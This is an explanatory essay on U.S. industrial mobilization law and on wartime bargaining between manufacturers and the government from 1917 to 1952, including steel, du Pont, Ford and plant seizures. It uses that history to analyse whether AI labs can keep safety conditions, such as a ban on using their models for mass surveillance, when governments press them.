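# What wartime industrial mobilization reveals about AI labs keeping safety conditions under state pressure

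## What is a supplier's condition, and what can a state do about it?

In an industrial mobilization, a state pays, persuades or compels private industry to meet military needs. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now sell to governments that treat AI as a matter of national security, and some labs want to limit how those governments use their models. Can a lab keep such limits when the government buying its models is in a hurry?

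American manufacturers faced much the same problem between 1917 and 1952, when they bargained with their government through two world wars and the Korean War. Most complied on negotiated terms, and a few refused. The first direct test for AI came in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept two conditions in a dispute with the Pentagon. Comparing a gunpowder factory with an AI lab requires a shared vocabulary and some knowledge of the powers Congress gave presidents over this period.

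### Six types of condition

A condition is a term that a supplier makes its cooperation depend on. Most conditions fall into six types. The examples here are invented.

| Type | An arms maker might ask for | An AI lab might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A fixed fee on top of its costs | A guaranteed yearly payment |
| Liability | Government cover if the powder works explodes | Government cover for lawsuits over the model's errors |
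| Safety in production | No running the line faster than its engineers think safe | No training run before security checks are complete |
| Control over design | No change to the engine without its consent | No removal of the model's trained refusals |
| End-use restriction | No transfer of the shells to a third country | No use of the model for mass surveillance |
| Right to leave | Freedom to stop production when the war ends | Freedom to withdraw the model if the buyer breaks the terms |

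A safety condition is one meant to prevent harm from how a product is made, tested, released or used, so it can appear in several rows. An engineer's speed limit on a production line and a ban on mass surveillance are both safety conditions, but the speed limit reduces the output the state receives, while the ban removes one of the state's options. Officials may object to losing that option even when they had no plans to use it.

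### Seven instruments, from mild to harsh

Most of an American president's powers to deal with a supplier's unwelcome condition came from four statutes. The National Defense Act of 1916 reorganized the army and the National Guard and covered the purchase of arms in wartime. The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 set up a military draft and included a section on factories. Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 to keep war plants running through strikes. It passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 to shift materials and factories to military work during the Korean War.

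Presidents can appeal to patriotism without a statute, but the U.S. *Defense Production Act of 1950* (DPA) gave such appeals a legal footing. It authorized the president to "encourage and promote voluntary action" to hold down prices, and to impose price ceilings only where voluntary action fell short. It also let him approve agreements among companies that antitrust law would normally forbid. Presidents tend to try voluntary measures first. The historian Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* that Truman signed the DPA in September 1950 and used it lightly at first, turning to its full powers only after China entered the Korean War in late November.

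Title III of the DPA added a way for the government to pay for capacity as well as goods. The government could guarantee a contractor's loans, lend to it directly, or commit in advance to buy raw materials, in some cases above the market price. Title III is still in use. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for oil refineries.

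A priority order puts the government ahead of a supplier's other customers. The 1916 act was the first of the four to authorize such orders. In section 120, the U.S. Congress gave the president's orders precedence over all of a manufacturer's existing orders, in time of war or when war was imminent. Such orders are now routine, and the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of them a year (Cecire, 2025, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*). Most of its suppliers presumably wanted the business anyway.

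Compelled acceptance goes further, because it reaches a company that would have declined the contract. Section 120 also allowed this. It covered any product that a firm usually made or was capable of making, and the Secretary of War decided what price was reasonable. Refusal was a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. In the 1940 act, the U.S. Congress (1940) repeated these powers almost word for word, extended them to the Navy, and left out the phrase about war. As a result, the government could issue compulsory orders to manufacturers in peacetime from September 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor. The DPA kept the power to "require acceptance and performance" of defense contracts but lowered the maximum penalty to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

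Plant seizure, in which the government takes temporary possession of a plant but usually not ownership, began in this series as the penalty for refusing a compulsory order. In 1916, if an owner refused an order, the president could take over the plant, have the Army's Ordnance Department run it, and pay a "fair and just" rent. The 1943 act (U.S. Congress, 1943) let the president seize any plant, mine or facility useful to the war, even if the owner had filled every order, once he had found that a strike or other labor disturbance was holding up the war effort.

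Presidents have needed authority from Congress to seize industrial property. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer*, and Justice Felix Frankfurter reviewed the precedents in his concurrence. Wilson had claimed a statute for each of his eleven industrial seizures. Of the twelve that Roosevelt made before the 1943 act, Frankfurter found only three comparable to Truman's, all between June and December of 1941, and he thought three too few to establish a presidential power. The DPA allowed the president to requisition equipment and facilities, but only when the need was immediate and he had tried every other means of getting them on fair terms. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

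Exclusion means that the state stops dealing with the supplier and may lead others to stop as well. None of the four statutes explicitly provided for it. An early form appears in an order Roosevelt issued to enforce the rulings of the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes. The order provided for agencies to withdraw "priorities, benefits or privileges", as well as contracts, from an employer that defied the board. Losing priorities could hurt a firm more than losing a contract, because without them it had trouble getting scarce materials. The modern counterpart is the supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's product from defense systems on security grounds.

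A state's most extreme option is to own the means of production, which leaves it no supplier to bargain with. The Army had arsenals long before 1916, but section 124 of that year's act provided $20 million for new plants to make nitrates, an ingredient of explosives and fertilizer. It required the government to build and run the plants alone, without private capital. The DPA allowed a halfway arrangement in which the government installed its own machines in a private company's factory.

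The ranking from mild to harsh is only rough. Exclusion can hurt a company more than seizure, because a seized company keeps ownership of its property and collects rent, while an excluded one may lose its largest customer for good. But for a firm that sells mostly to civilians, exclusion could be a nuisance and a compulsory order a disaster.

These powers also affect some types of condition more than others. Under Section 120, a supplier could not insist on its own price, because the Secretary set it, or on its own design, because refusing to make the "kind, quantity, or quality" of goods he ordered was grounds for seizure. Conditions on safety in production had slightly more protection. In 1940 Congress added that existing state and federal laws on the health and safety of employees would still apply in the plants, which preserved the legal minimum but not a company's own stricter rules.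 Neither the 1916 section nor the 1940 one mentions end use. Congress may have seen no need for a rule, since a rifle maker has little say over a rifle once the Army has it.

### A bargaining model

This section uses a deliberately simplified model of when a supplier's condition survives state pressure. In the model, the state is a single buyer, every option has a known price, and there is one round of bargaining.

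The state can accept the condition (losing A), replace the supplier (losing R) or compel the supplier (losing C). It accepts when A is smaller than both R and C. The supplier holds the condition when the value it places on it (V) is larger than what it will lose by refusing (L). R depends on the state's outside option, meaning what it can do if there is no agreement, and L depends on the supplier's.

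Suppose a lab sells a defense ministry a model for intelligence analysis, on condition that nobody uses it to track the country's own citizens. All figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. Accepting the condition costs the ministry 40, because analysts must do some work by slower means. Replacing the lab would cost 100, mostly from the delay in moving classified work to another model. Compelling the lab would cost 70, from lawsuits and from engineers who deliberately work slowly or resign. Accepting is therefore cheapest. The lab values the condition at 60 and would lose at most a contract worth 30 by refusing to drop it, so it refuses. The ministry can't pay the lab to drop the condition either, because it would offer at most 40 and the lab would want at least 60.

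Now a rival's model gets clearance for the same classified network, and the cost of replacing the lab drops from 100 to 15, with every other number unchanged. Replacing the lab now costs the ministry less than accepting its condition, so the ministry switches. The lab still values its condition at 60 against a loss of 30, so it keeps the condition and loses the contract. Nobody uses the lab's model to track citizens, but the ministry may well use the rival's to do so.

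The ministry can also increase what the lab loses by refusing. If the ministry threatens to make its other contractors drop the lab's products, the lab stands to lose a further 90, for a total of 120. A lab that values the condition at 60 then gives it up.

Much of mobilization law can be read as an attempt to change these numbers before a crisis. The 1916 act required the Secretary of War to list every private arms plant in the country and the other factories that could convert, and to plan those conversions. It also let him buy the gauges, dies and detailed drawings that a new manufacturer would need. These measures lower R, as do loans to a competitor under Title III of the DPA. Prison terms raise L, while fair compensation lowers it, because an owner who loses his plant but collects rent has less to fear from refusing.

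C, the cost of compulsion, is the hardest of the costs to judge. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, imagines a president who orders the largest American arms makers to put new weapons ahead of older systems and some foreign sales. The companies, which earn about 40 percent of their revenue abroad, sue. Ward, a Pentagon official who works on the industrial base, worries less about the government losing than about the delay: "A mobilization delayed by years of litigation is a failed one." His scenario isn't evidence of how real executives would behave, but he has a point about uncertainty. Courts have rarely ruled on the DPA, partly because presidents since Truman have seldom used it in ways that companies wanted to fight, so neither side can estimate C with confidence.

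Urgency can help or hurt the supplier. A ministry that cannot wait a year finds the supplier more expensive to replace, but the same emergency may make judges and the public more tolerant of compulsion. The model also leaves out precedent. Officials may reject a condition that would cost them almost nothing because they expect later suppliers to ask for the same, or because they think a company should not set terms for an army at all. In that case, the true value of A is far higher than the direct cost of accepting the condition.

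### What it means to keep a condition

A supplier can get a state to agree to a condition and still lose that condition later. Three tests distinguish a condition a supplier has kept from one it has only announced.

A supplier's condition is stronger if it is written into the contract. A minister's spoken assurance may be sincere, but it does not bind the minister's successor and gives a court little to enforce.

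Another test is whether the buyer obeys the condition in practice, which someone must be able to check. A manufacturer can watch its own production line, but it seldom sees where its shells land. Practice can differ from the written terms in either direction. Wartime managers could ignore the safety laws that Congress left in force in 1940, and a state can respect a limit that it refuses to put in writing.

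The last is whether the condition is still in force after the emergency. Some emergency powers end on schedule. Under the 1943 act, the government had to return a plant within sixty days of restoring its normal output, and its authority to run seized plants lapsed six months after the end of hostilities. Other powers last much longer than the crisis that produced them. The 1916 powers to order, prioritize and seize survive in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provisions, for use in war or when war is imminent. The DPA has had an expiry date from the beginning (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), but Congress has renewed it at least 53 times by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. In October 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported another use of the law, which Congress wrote for the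 Korean War. A supplier that agrees to suspend a condition "for the duration" would therefore be safer with a calendar date in the contract.

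## What terms did companies win by holding back their cooperation?

American companies seldom refused war work outright in either world war. More often they said they wanted to help but delayed signing until the terms improved. Delay hurt the government more than it hurt the companies, at least while they had other customers. The better terms they won are a rough measure of how hard they were to replace.

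### Steel and copper in 1917

In March 1917, a few weeks before the United States entered the First World War, the Navy was negotiating the price of steel plate. One official suggested $2.90 per hundred pounds. Elbert Gary, the head of U.S. Steel, who spoke for most of the industry, offered $3.50. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels refused because the government had never paid more than $2.90. Once war was declared, the steelmakers wanted more than $4 for ship plate, and Bernard Baruch, the financier who handled raw materials for the government, could not persuade them to accept less. This account comes from the Nye Committee's *Munitions Industry* (1936), the report of a Senate investigation into the arms business. The committee found that by June the mills would not accept an order without an agreed price, and much of the military's buying had stalled.

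The steelmakers could wait because other customers were paying far more. The market price of plate rose from $5.88 in April to $9.00 in July, according to Cuff and Urofsky (1970), in *The Steel Industry and Price-Fixing During World War I*.

In May, President Wilson discussed shaming the steel companies by naming a price that left a profit of 10 to 20 percent, making any company that rejected it do so in writing, and then appealing to the country. Daniels (1917), in *Diary of Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels*, noted on July 7 that Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, planned to demand the mills' production costs and to take the mills over if their owners would not give the right price. Six weeks earlier, Baker had advised Wilson that neither Congress nor the public would accept federal control of the steel industry. The War Industries Board, a new agency for coordinating war production,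 also threatened to seize the mills. Baruch, who sat on the Board, later admitted to the Nye Committee that he didn't know how it would have carried out the threat.

The two sides settled on September 24, with plate at $3.25. The Board presented this as a cut from $11, but the trade journal *Iron Age* complained that the Board had exaggerated at least one of the old prices, that of pig iron. The new plate price was 35 cents above the government's March figure and 25 cents below Gary's. The steelmakers did well at this price. Cuff and Urofsky put U.S. Steel's average return on investment in the war years at over 15 percent after tax, and that of Bethlehem and the other companies at 24 percent.

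So the threat may have helped bring the industry's price down from $4, but not as far as the government's price. Gary thought the danger had been real. Some years later, TIME reported his claim that the Treasury Secretary had proposed taking over the industry in late 1917 or early 1918 and that the steelmakers' protests had stopped him.

Copper is a simpler case, because the government knew what copper cost. The producers turned down a little over 22 cents a pound in August 1917. The Federal Trade Commission then reported that their average cost was 13.6 cents and that 97 percent of output cost less than 20. The producers turned down 22 cents as well, asked for 25, and got 23½. John Ryan of the Anaconda company told the Board that it could not possibly commandeer all the small mines, and he was probably right. Still, holding out for six weeks gained the industry only about a cent a pound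 over the first offer.

### Du Pont and the Old Hickory powder plant

The government had fewer alternatives for gunpowder. Du Pont said it controlled about 90 percent of the country's capacity to make smokeless powder. In the fall of 1917, the War Department decided it needed a vast new plant. It offered to pay all of du Pont's expenses, advance the company $1 million toward its profit, and let arbitrators decide how much more profit it should get.

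The directors rejected the offer on the advice of Pierre du Pont, who wrote that they could not agree to "allowing our own patriotism to interfere with our duties as trustees" for the stockholders. He was one of the ten largest stockholders himself. The War Department then said it would build the plant itself and appointed a man with no apparent experience of making powder. Du Pont declined to help him. General Crozier, the head of Army ordnance, concluded that the government needed the powder at any price and could get it quickly only through du Pont.

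Du Pont and the government signed on January 29, 1918, about three months after the talks began. The terms suggest what the company had been holding out for. The government paid the whole cost of building the Old Hickory plant near Nashville, about $83 million according to the Tennessee Virtual Archive. It also paid du Pont a fee of $1, the same nominal fee the company later took for its plutonium contract. The government agreed to protect du Pont from all loss by "accident, fire, flood, explosion, or otherwise", and one Army officer read the contract as covering the cost of the company's own mistakes. Du Pont's profit came from running the plant. It made $1,961,560 before the war ended and would have made about $15 million in a full year.

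The Nye Committee's counsel later turned this into a scandal by accusing du Pont of making a 39,231 percent profit, which the company denied, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Profits from War*. The figure is the operating profit divided by a capital of $5,000. It means little as a rate of return, but it shows that the du Pont subsidiary had almost no capital of its own at stake.

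Du Pont had learned to bargain this way from foreign customers. In October 1914, France ordered eight million pounds of cannon powder at more than twice the price the U.S. government had been paying. France paid half in advance, which financed most of the new plant (Financial History, 2017). Remington and Winchester, which did not insist on such terms, paid for their own expansion to make rifles for the Allies, fell behind on deliveries, and came close to bankruptcy when the customers canceled.

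The Nye Committee slightly overstated the case in thinking that the government had no real alternative to du Pont's terms. Some of the opposition to a deal was political. There were objections to giving one company so large a contract, so the War Department hired a New York engineering firm to build a second plant at Nitro, West Virginia (West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *January 17, 1918*). The government could evidently build a powder plant without du Pont, but Nitro was still nearing completion at the Armistice in November 1918, while Old Hickory had produced its first powder on July 2, according to SNAC, a directory of archival collections. In the bargaining model, R, the cost of replacing the supplier, was therefore mostly delay.

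### Why threats of seizure were weak

The Nye Committee called these episodes "strikes by industry" and gave several reasons why the government tended to lose them. One was that, under Supreme Court rulings, a seizure could leave an owner as well off as before, or better. The Court had ruled that the owner of commandeered copper was entitled to the generous price the War Industries Board had fixed, and in a coal case it allowed export prices, which were higher than domestic ones. Another reason was that the government lacked managers. Baruch could not recall it taking over a single important industrial company, because it had nobody to run one and the change itself would have wrecked output.

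Officials also knew less than the companies they were negotiating with. The Army's ordnance branch alone was signing about 100 contracts a day, often without knowing what the goods cost to make. Many officials came from the industries they were buying from. Companies held back their cooperation in private, so the government could not easily turn public opinion against them, and some of these disputes stayed secret for sixteen years.

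Advance payments could also weaken the government's bargaining position. The War Department advanced about $355 million to contractors during the war, nearly a third of it to du Pont and its subsidiaries. At one point the subsidiary building Old Hickory held more government cash than it expected to be owed at the end, so it was the government that had to pursue a settlement.

The committee was hostile to the arms business, and part of its argument is hard to test. It conceded that it had found only occasional strikes, and explained that industry usually got what it wanted without one. That may be true, but it treats both a strike and the absence of one as evidence of industry's power. The government also had leverage, because it could cut off a stubborn manufacturer's supply of materials, which was much easier than running its factory. Even so, Baruch had to negotiate with the steel and motor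 industries (1914-1918-online).

### The delays of 1940

In June 1940, as France fell, Congress gave the Army about $400 million for more than 4,000 aircraft. Seven weeks later, the Army had signed contracts for 33 of them. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, gave these figures in August at hearings of the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, published as *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940).

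The aircraft makers worried about limits on their profits and the cost of new factories. The Vinson-Trammell Act capped profits on government ships and aircraft at 7 and 8 percent, according to TIME's *War Front*. Congress had changed those limits at almost the moment the money became available, and was now debating a new tax on excess profits as well. American firms built planes much as the Swiss built watches, Stimson said, and would need far larger plants to build thousands. Tax law made a company spread the cost of a plant over its useful life, perhaps 20 years. If the emergency ended after four or five years, the company would have an idle factory and most of its cost still to deduct.

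Under existing law, a company that permanently abandoned a plant could deduct the remaining cost, but only in that year, when its war profits would probably be gone. The Treasury also offered to settle in advance how much of a plant's cost a company could charge to a contract, provided the Secretary of War or the Navy certified that the plant would be useless afterward. The secretaries mostly declined because they could not know this. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen, 1944), an internal history written for the War Production Board, describes these and other failed attempts at relief.

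The companies wanted to deduct the whole cost in about five years. By 1941, federal taxes took 62 percent of a large company's earnings above a certain level (TIME's *Freeze in Steel*). Suppose a manufacturer builds a plant for $10 million and earns enough that all its deductions come off income taxed at that rate. The two schedules then compare as follows.

| | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
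| Deduction each year | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Tax saved each year | $1.24 million | $0.31 million |
| Tax saved after 5 years | $6.2 million | $1.55 million |
| Cost still to deduct after 5 years | none | $7.5 million |

If the tax rate never changed and the plant stayed in use, both schedules would eventually save $6.2 million. But suppose peace comes after five years, the company abandons the plant, and the tax rate drops to 30 percent. On the slow schedule, the company can deduct the remaining $7.5 million, but this saves only $2.25 million. That brings its total savings to $3.8 million, which is $2.4 million less than on the fast schedule. The difference is larger if the company has little or no profit in the year it closes the plant.

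Stimson denied that this was a strike. He told the committees that he knew of no tendency in industry "to hold back on the Army", and blamed uncertainty instead. But he had not talked to the manufacturers himself, and he needed Congress to pass the bill. Allen quotes Edward Stettinius, a former chairman of U.S. Steel who was advising the government on materials, privately telling colleagues in July that makers of light armor plate "will not begin operations" until the government settled the tax question.

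Some officials wanted to attach conditions to the fast write-off. A draft of the bill would have barred a company that used it from altering the plant without permission from the Army or Navy. If they refused, the government would have had to buy the plant, for as little as $1. The Advisory Commission, which Roosevelt had appointed to organize defense production, argued that few people would risk their own money on such terms, and the War and Navy departments agreed. The Senate Finance Committee dropped the clause. The final law required only a certificate, either that the company's contracts protected the government's interest in the plant or that the government was not paying for it.

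Roosevelt signed the law on October 8, 1940. It suspended the Vinson-Trammell profit limits and allowed the five-year write-off, but it also created the excess profits tax. The companies had won nearly everything they asked for on plant costs.

### Plants and contracts without risk

Private investors put up some money after October, but not enough. Allen found that public financing came to play the dominant role in building war plants, though officials had assumed in the summer of 1940 that private capital would pay for most of them. The government usually paid for and owned the factory, and a company ran it. This spared the company the risk of being left with a useless plant, and the government didn't have to find its own managers, a problem that had made seizure so impractical in 1917.

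The standard contract for uncertain work was cost-plus-fixed-fee. In the First World War, some contracts had paid suppliers their costs plus a percentage of those costs, which rewarded waste, and Congress later outlawed them (*Acquisition in World War II*). If a contract with an expected cost of $50 million and a 6 percent fee ended up costing $60 million, a percentage fee would rise from $3 million to $3.6 million, while a fixed fee would stay at $3 million. The fixed fee removes the reward for overspending, but the government still pays the extra $10 million.

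### The carmakers, and Ford's refusal

The car industry had the factories and engineers that the military wanted, and its best market in years. It built more than three million passenger cars in 1941 and stopped only in February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor. The companies had little reason to convert first and lose their market to competitors. Conversion was also expensive, particularly for middle-sized firms. But the government had not asked the car companies to convert fully. Allen shows that the Advisory Commission had chosen to add defense work to ordinary business where this caused no delay, because so many plants and workers were idle. William Knudsen, who led the commission's production work, had been president of General Motors.

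Henry Ford objected for a different reason. In June 1940, his son Edsel agreed to build 9,000 Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engines, 6,000 for the Royal Air Force and 3,000 for the U.S. Army. When the British press announced the deal, Henry Ford canceled it. According to *This Day In History*, he told a reporter, "We are not doing business with the British government or any other ..." TIME's *Business* described a narrower position, that he would build engines for American defense but not for Britain. His position was not entirely consistent, since Ford's British company already had a contract to make Merlins for the British government.

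Ford's condition was an end-use restriction under the first section's typology, because it concerned who would receive the engines. Washington could have accepted it and taken the 3,000 engines for itself. Instead, the Advisory Commission ended the talks, citing Ford's refusal to build for Britain, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Aero Engines* (1940). The government could not easily have forced him, because Congress did not allow compulsory orders in peacetime until September.

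Knudsen turned to Packard, a smaller carmaker. Its president spoke of spending $30 million on retooling, hiring 14,000 workers and reaching 840 engines a month within 15 months, but his directors hesitated (TIME's *Manufacturing*). Packard accepted after Britain offered to pay for the new plant and supply the machine tools (Aircraft Production's *Packard-Built Merlins*, 1943). Photograph captions at the Detroit Public Library date the contract to September 3, 1940, and the dedication of the production line to August 2, 1941.

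Ford kept his condition and lost the contract, and Britain got its engines after a delay of about ten weeks. His refusal to drop the condition does not seem to have hurt his later business, since his company went on to run the huge Willow Run bomber plant. Packard's only known hesitation was over matters that money could settle.

### What the government took back

Some of the companies' gains did not last, mainly because of the excess profits tax. Congress had also used such a tax in the First World War, at rates of up to 70 percent, but Cuff and Urofsky concluded that inexperienced collectors and chaotic accounting kept it from holding profits down. Congress raised the new tax to 90 percent in 1942. The higher rate took back a large share of war profits, but it also made the 1940 concession more valuable. A company that deducted $2 million a year from income taxed at 90 percent could save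 up to $1.8 million, compared with $1.24 million in the earlier example.

Renegotiation was a more direct method. In April 1942, Congress let the military departments reopen signed contracts and recover profits they judged excessive. Companies soon pushed back. The record of the Senate Finance Committee's hearings that September, *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942), contains rival redrafts of the law and amendments proposed by a manufacturer, Minnesota Mining. Aircraft makers later asked for special treatment, arguing that the risks of their expansion threatened the industry's survival (Aerospace Industries Association's *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*). This was much the same argument as in 1940, although public money had since paid for much of that expansion.

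The government did worse when it sold its plants. After the First World War, the New York Shipbuilding company paid about $500,000 for a yard that had cost the government $14 million. The yard stood on the company's own land, so nobody else could readily use it, and the company had arranged the purchase before construction began. The Navy agreed to give another shipbuilder a $2.5 million plant for nothing because, according to the builder's president, officials did not want a contract to show a profit above 10 percent. A Nashville firm bought Old Hickory in 1920 for about $3.5 million, and du Pont bought it from that firm in 1923 to make rayon and cellophane.

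By November 1943, the Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1943) was already addressing how companies might acquire government plants after the war. Some of the later sales resembled earlier ones. U.S. Steel, for example, bought the Geneva steelworks in Utah in 1946 for less than $50 million, about a quarter of what it had cost the government. But in aluminum, the government transferred plants that Alcoa had built and run to two competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser. That ended Alcoa's near-monopoly and gave the government other suppliers for a future mobilization.

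### Strike or prudence?

Historians disagree about what these bargains show. One group extends the Nye Committee's view to 1940, arguing that companies withheld their cooperation and the government had to offer them favorable terms to get it. Murray Rothbard went further in the Mises Institute's *War Collectivism in World War I*, arguing that big business largely ran the First World War economy through the government. If so, companies had little need to withhold cooperation.

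Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) describes business and government in the Second World War as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". Executives hesitated to join the buildup because they remembered the regulation and taxes of the First World War and the Nye hearings, where they had been branded merchants of death. Once they joined, they dealt with canceled orders, changing specifications, paperwork, renegotiated profits and, in some cases, government seizure.

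Duncan (2017), in a review of Wilson's *Destructive Creation*, praised the research but thought it supported a more mixed conclusion. Wilson plays down the dominance of large corporations by pointing to the growth of subcontracting, yet the biggest firms held most of the prime contracts. Cancellations hurt some manufacturers, while Boeing's orders for the B-29 bomber grew. General Motors and du Pont found loopholes in the excess profits tax. Duncan also noted that the government seized some companies to break strikes and others for defying union agreements, which doesn't fit the view that business was in control or the view that it was under attack.

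The two accounts may fit different episodes. Copper producers who refused 22 cents for a metal that cost them less than 14 were not protecting themselves from ruin, and "strike" seems a fair word for what they did. The aircraft makers of 1940 faced the danger that had nearly destroyed Remington and Winchester. A prudent board would have hesitated even if it badly wanted to help, and it would also have noticed that hesitating brought better terms. Wilson is persuasive about how much executives disliked the arrangement, but their companies could still have gotten good terms from it.

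All of these disputes except Ford's were about money or risk: the price of steel, the profit on powder, who would pay for an explosion, and who would be left with an empty factory. A state can accept such conditions relatively easily. The two sides can settle on a figure between their offers, as they did over copper, and the state can later recover some of what it gave away through taxes or renegotiation. Compromising on whether an engine goes to Britain is much harder. Ford's condition was the only one here that would have limited what the government could do with the product, and the government chose to find another supplier.

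## What happened to companies that refused outright?

Ford refused in 1940, before Congress allowed compulsory orders in peacetime. Over the next five years, several employers who refused government demands lost control of their plants, as Smith & Wesson had in 1918.

### How many seizures there were, and why

In the First World War, the government took over 385 major railroads, 855 smaller ones, four steamship companies and the cable and telegraph facilities of 21 communications firms. *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1877-1945* (Laurie and Cole, 1997), an Army history, gives these figures and attributes most of the takeovers to attempts to prevent labor disputes. Justice Frankfurter's count of eleven industrial seizures under Wilson is much lower, presumably because he counted orders rather than companies.

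Laurie and Cole count 64 government seizures of plants, railroads and city transport systems during the Second World War. The War Department carried out 29 of them, which affected two million workers, and other agencies carried out 35. The War Department had seized only four plants before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943. By the summer of 1945, the government was taking over about one plant a week.

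The great majority of the 64 arose from labor problems. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen wartime seizures during labor disputes, which would be at least three quarters of the total. Blackman's 1967 book, which covers more than the world wars, lists 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes. In 49 seizures, the government was enforcing a ruling that one side contested.

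| Cause of the seizure | Who was refusing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A strike | Workers or their union | North American Aviation (1941), the coal mines (1943) |
| Defiance of a labor ruling | Usually the employer, sometimes a union | Smith & Wesson (1918), S. A. Woods (1942) |
| Poor production | Nobody | Brewster Aeronautical (1942), which fell behind on aircraft |

These cases are only indirect evidence about safety conditions, because the employers objected to terms the government wanted them to give their workers, not to supplying the military or to how it used their products. The most common of these terms was "maintenance of membership", a rule that workers who belonged to the union had to stay in it for the length of the contract. Still, many employers opposed this rule on principle and would not accept it in exchange for money, so the seizures show how the state treated suppliers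 when payment could not change their position.

The purpose of seizure also changed during the war. In 1941, the Army took over plants mainly to restart production. In November 1943, it took over tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that were processing leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. Their workers had defied the National War Labor Board, which had no power to enforce its rulings. John Ohly, an official in the War Department's labor branch, wrote in a memo that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such"; it cared about the no-strike policy. Ohly also wrote a history of the seizures, which the Army eventually published as *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (1999). Fairchild and Grossman's *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959) draws much of its account from his work.

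### One seizure from order to return

S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery company, refused a government order while its plant was running normally. It had two plants in South Boston, one making woodworking machines and the other making shells and shot for the Army. In the spring of 1942, its talks with the union broke down over the union's demands for maintenance of membership, arbitration of all disputes arising from the contract, and a procedure for changing production rates.

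The dispute reached the War Labor Board in May, and on August 1 the board ordered the company to accept all three terms. The company refused, and the board referred the case to Roosevelt on August 18. The next day he ordered the War Department to take possession. The workers had not gone on strike, because the board had assured the union that it would enforce the order. Robert Patterson, the Acting Secretary of War, said that no company or union could "defy the mandate of this impartial tribunal" with impunity.

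The Army first tried to persuade the managers to settle with the union and help run the plant, but they refused both. It couldn't have them replaced, because the president and vice president held a controlling interest in the company. Officials also doubted that the Army could legally impose the terms itself. It was unclear, for example, whether it could make people on a federal payroll stay in a union, or whether it could use public money to pay for a back-dated raise that the company had promised.

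In late September, the Army decided to bring in another private firm, the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery. Murray agreed to sign a union contract containing the three terms and ran the plants as the Army's agent for the rest of the war.

The Ordnance Department soon found that it could get enough shells from other suppliers at lower cost, and it proposed several times to end the contract. But the lumber industry was short of the woodworking machines that Woods made, and Murray was reluctant to keep making them without the more profitable shell work. Patterson and the labor branch also thought that closing the plant would damage the government's labor policy. So the Army kept buying the more expensive shells. It returned the plants at the end of August 1945, three years after taking them.

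The government's decision looks like a poor one in the first section's bargaining model. Giving in to the company would almost certainly have caused a strike, but only at one of several shell suppliers. Accepting three years of expensive shells makes more sense if officials wanted to deter other employers from defying the board. A supplier that expects to be left alone because its defiance does little harm can badly misjudge its position if the state decides to make an example of it.

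In most seizures, managers cooperated, and the company usually ran its own plant as the Army's agent. Some of these plants operated on company funds and others on government funds, which partly determined who kept the profits. An owner who lost money through a seizure could sue for compensation, but this was slow. The government took over the coal mines in 1943, but the Supreme Court did not decide until 1951, in *United States v. Pewee Coal*, that the takeover had been a taking of property. Pewee recovered about $2,200, the part of its losses that it could trace to the government's decisions.

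Fairchild and Grossman conclude that seizing plants worked well for maintaining production and was effective for enforcing rulings "for the duration of the seizure". An owner willing to wait might be free to contest a ruling again once the state gave up control of the plant.

### Smith & Wesson loses its factory

Smith & Wesson made pistols for the Army in Springfield, Massachusetts. In 1918, its managers fired union organizers and unionized workers who were asking for higher wages. The War Department, its main customer, tried to mediate and failed. The First World War's National War Labor Board then proposed a compromise that included a partial raise and recognition of the workers' right to bargain collectively. The directors told the War Department that they would not comply.

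Secretary of War Baker used section 120 of the 1916 act to order the company to produce the pistols it owed under its contracts. When the company indicated it would still refuse, the War Department took over the factory on September 13, and the employees went back to work. The department created the National Operating Corporation to manage this firm and any others it seized.

This answered Baruch's objection that the government had nobody to run a seized company, at least for one factory. But running a pistol factory with its workforce intact was a much smaller job than running the steel industry would have been. According to Laurie and Cole, the seizure was also the only major one by the War Department in that war to arise from a labor dispute.

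### Air Associates loses its president

Air Associates made aircraft parts in Bendix, New Jersey. In the summer of 1941, its workers voted narrowly to join the United Automobile Workers, and a series of strikes followed. The company's president, Leroy Hill, hired replacements. The National Defense Mediation Board, a forerunner of the Second World War's labor board, wanted him to give the strikers their jobs back immediately, even if that meant removing the replacements.

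Accounts differ on how stubborn Hill was. Fairchild and Grossman write that management repeatedly challenged the union's certification and refused to cooperate with the mediators. *A Tale of Infamy* (Baird 1992), a strongly pro-management article, presents Hill as repeatedly making concessions. He offered to take all the strikers back within 30 days, and later to pay them while they waited. Patterson and William Knudsen, by then head of the Office of Production Management, accepted this in late October. The union did not, and within days Roosevelt ordered immediate reinstatement.

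The Army's air forces had warned Hill that they would cancel his contracts if the situation did not improve, but then found they could not quickly move the orders elsewhere. Being hard to replace had helped du Pont get better terms in 1917, but it had the opposite effect for Hill. The government would neither accept his position nor go without the parts, so compulsion was its only remaining option.

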